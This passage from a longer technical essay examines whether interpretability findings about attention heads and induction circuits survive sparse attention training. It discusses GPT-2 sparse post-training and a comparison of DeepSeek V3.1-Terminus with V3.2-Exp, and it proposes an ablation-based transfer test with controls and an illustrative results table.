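Draye and colleagues used sparse post-training to leave under half a percent of attention connections active while keeping almost the original loss. A connection from token $i$ to token $j$ opens with a probability that depends on $q_i \cdot k_j$. If it stays closed, its weight is set to zero after softmax, so the other weights don't grow. In GPT-2, a query in an average head has far fewer than one open connection, so most heads output nothing at most positions.

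The drop from 61 heads to nine was measured on a prompt in which GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters. Each of the nine attended to a single earlier position at a fixed distance, as an induction head does on repeated text. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Draye and colleagues say that the features behind these heads' queries and keys agree with what Kamath and colleagues found for this kind of prompt.

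That supports some continuity. The sparse model still copies by induction, and fine-tuning started from the original weights. But its nine-head circuit can't simply be the original circuit with 52 unnecessary heads removed. The study's threshold was 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. If the original model's nine most important heads had already met that threshold, its circuit would also have had nine heads. Either the remaining heads came to contribute more to that preference, or the others stopped contributing.

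The head counts don't show whether the nine are among the 61. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so nine picked at random would include about four of the original 61. An overlap of four would therefore be no evidence of continuity, while an overlap of all nine would occur by chance only about once in 3,300 draws. Even then, a researcher would have to check that each head still did the same job.

The toy models that add two-digit numbers look more like a case of replacement. But Draye and colleagues trained the two models separately, so their results can't show that sparse training turned one mechanism into the other.

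On balance, these experiments suggest that a general claim, such as that models copy repeated text by induction, may be more likely to remain true after sparse training than a list of the heads responsible. The experiments used short texts and a method with no fixed token budget, so they can't show how V3.2 adapted to its indexer.

### A test of transfer

Whether a finding transfers is something researchers can measure directly. The four runs proposed for V3.2, with a short and a long prompt and with selection on and off, separate length from selection for one head. A fuller test would use many prompts, compare many heads and add a random selector:

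1. Restate the finding as a prediction, for example that removing a given head lowers the score of "Sally" relative to "Mary" by 2 logits.
2. Run the original short prompts with full attention to reproduce the finding.
3. Put the same material in texts of the length that users send, with the relevant passage at several positions.
4. Run the long texts with full attention, with the deployed selection, and with the same number of tokens chosen at random.
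5. In each condition, record what the heads write, how much the answer changes when each one is ablated, and how the heads rank by that change.

The long run with full attention controls for length. A head may weaken over 30,000 tokens because more tokens compete for its attention, even if the model attends to all of them. The random selector controls for the effect of removing tokens, regardless of which ones are removed. It should always keep the first and latest tokens, or it will fail for the same reasons that made earlier random baselines look bad. If it picks 2,048 of 32,768 tokens, it keeps each of the other tokens only about 6% of the time, so the test needs many draws.

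Another useful control is to apply the selection from an unrelated text of the same length, which keeps any preference for certain positions but removes the match to the content. Yang and Li used a similar control when they tried to repair heads that had lost most of their tokens. Adding back the correct summary of the missing values removed the error completely, while adding a summary from another document made the error 44% larger on average.

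All runs should use the same attention code. In the counterfactual study, two implementations of full attention differed by 0.044 logits on average. That difference was far smaller than the study's main effects, but it could matter for a head whose ablation changes the answer by 0.05.

Researchers can measure the change in a head's output as a share of the original output, $\|o^{\text{deployed}} - o^{\text{full}}\| / \|o^{\text{full}}\|$. This measure alone doesn't show whether the mechanism has changed, since a head may write more strongly without competing tokens and still play the same role. The ablation effects show whether the model depends on the head's output. To interpret a change in the ranking, researchers also need to know how well two rankings agree when both come from full attention. If two halves of the prompts give rankings that correlate at 0.80 under full attention, a correlation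 of 0.78 between full and deployed attention shows excellent agreement, but 0.40 does not.

Here are some possible results for one head, with invented ablation effects in logits:

| Short text, full attention | Long text, full | Long text, deployed | Long text, random | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 | The finding transfers |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Selection stops the head from contributing |
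| 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | The head fades with length alone |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | The finding transfers, but almost any selection would do |

The pattern in the first row would be evidence that the finding transfers, if it repeats across prompts and positions and the same heads rank highest. The pattern in the second row would refute transfer. If the model still answers correctly in that case but depends on other heads, those heads have taken over, which is the risk described in P4. If the model also answers incorrectly, the finding fails at that length, but no other mechanism has replaced the original.

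The full test would take about 625,000 runs on V3.2, because it would ablate each of the model's 7,808 attention heads separately on 20 prompts in four conditions. A more practical version would ablate only the heads named in the finding and a random sample of a few hundred others.

### V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp as a matched pair

DeepSeek's two models are obvious candidates for such a test. Their only architectural difference is the indexer and its selection step, DeepSeek used the same post-training strategy for both, and both sets of weights are public. DeepSeek also kept V3.1-Terminus available through its API until 15 October 2025 so that customers could compare the two.

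V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp are less well matched than they look, because V3.2-Exp also received 943.7 billion more tokens of training with selection switched on. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads had formed after about 5 billion tokens, so V3.2-Exp had plenty of training in which its heads could reorganise. The additional data had the same distribution as the long texts used for V3.1-Terminus, and the learning rate was low, at 0.0000073. Both details make a large change less likely, but neither shows how much the heads changed.

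Short prompts can partly separate the effects of training and selection. On a 500-token prompt, both models attend to every token, so any difference between their heads comes from training, not from selection on that prompt. Suppose ablating a head lowers the measured logit by 2.0 in V3.1-Terminus and 1.6 in V3.2-Exp on short prompts, and by 1.8 and 1.4 on long ones. The gap is 0.4 at both lengths, so there is no sign that selection matters for this head. If the effect in V3.2-Exp on long prompts is 0.3 instead, the gap grows to 1.5. The additional 1.1 could come from selection or from training that specifically changed how the model handles long texts.

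Running V3.2-Exp with full attention helps only partly, since it wasn't trained that way. A researcher could also make V3.1-Terminus sparse without retraining it by keeping, in each layer, the 2,048 tokens that receive the most attention across all heads, which is what the V3.2 indexer learned to predict. If a head keeps its role in the sparse V3.1-Terminus but loses it in V3.2-Exp, the later training or the indexer's mistakes are more likely causes than the 2,048-token limit. Comparing the two base models would also remove differences caused by post-training.

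The missing control is a copy of V3.1 trained on the same 943.7 billion tokens with full attention. Probably only a large developer could afford to train it, but the experiment is feasible with a model of about a billion parameters. One copy would continue training with selection and two with full attention, on the same data in different orders. Comparing the two full-attention copies would show how much heads drift without any change in attention.

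*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes a conversion to sparse attention that takes about a hundred training steps, compared with 15,000 in DeepSeek's sparse stage. Like DuoAttention, the method keeps the full cache only for retrieval heads, on the grounds that the model has already divided its heads this way. Because so few steps are enough, it is less plausible that the conversion replaces the mechanism entirely, but researchers would still have to compare the heads before and after.

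As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have compared individual heads in V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, or run the full test on any deployed model with a trained selector. The counterfactual study comes closest, and it also controls for position by rotating its inserted passages through all six orders. But it measures how the answer changes, not which heads are responsible, and it covers only models trained with full attention.
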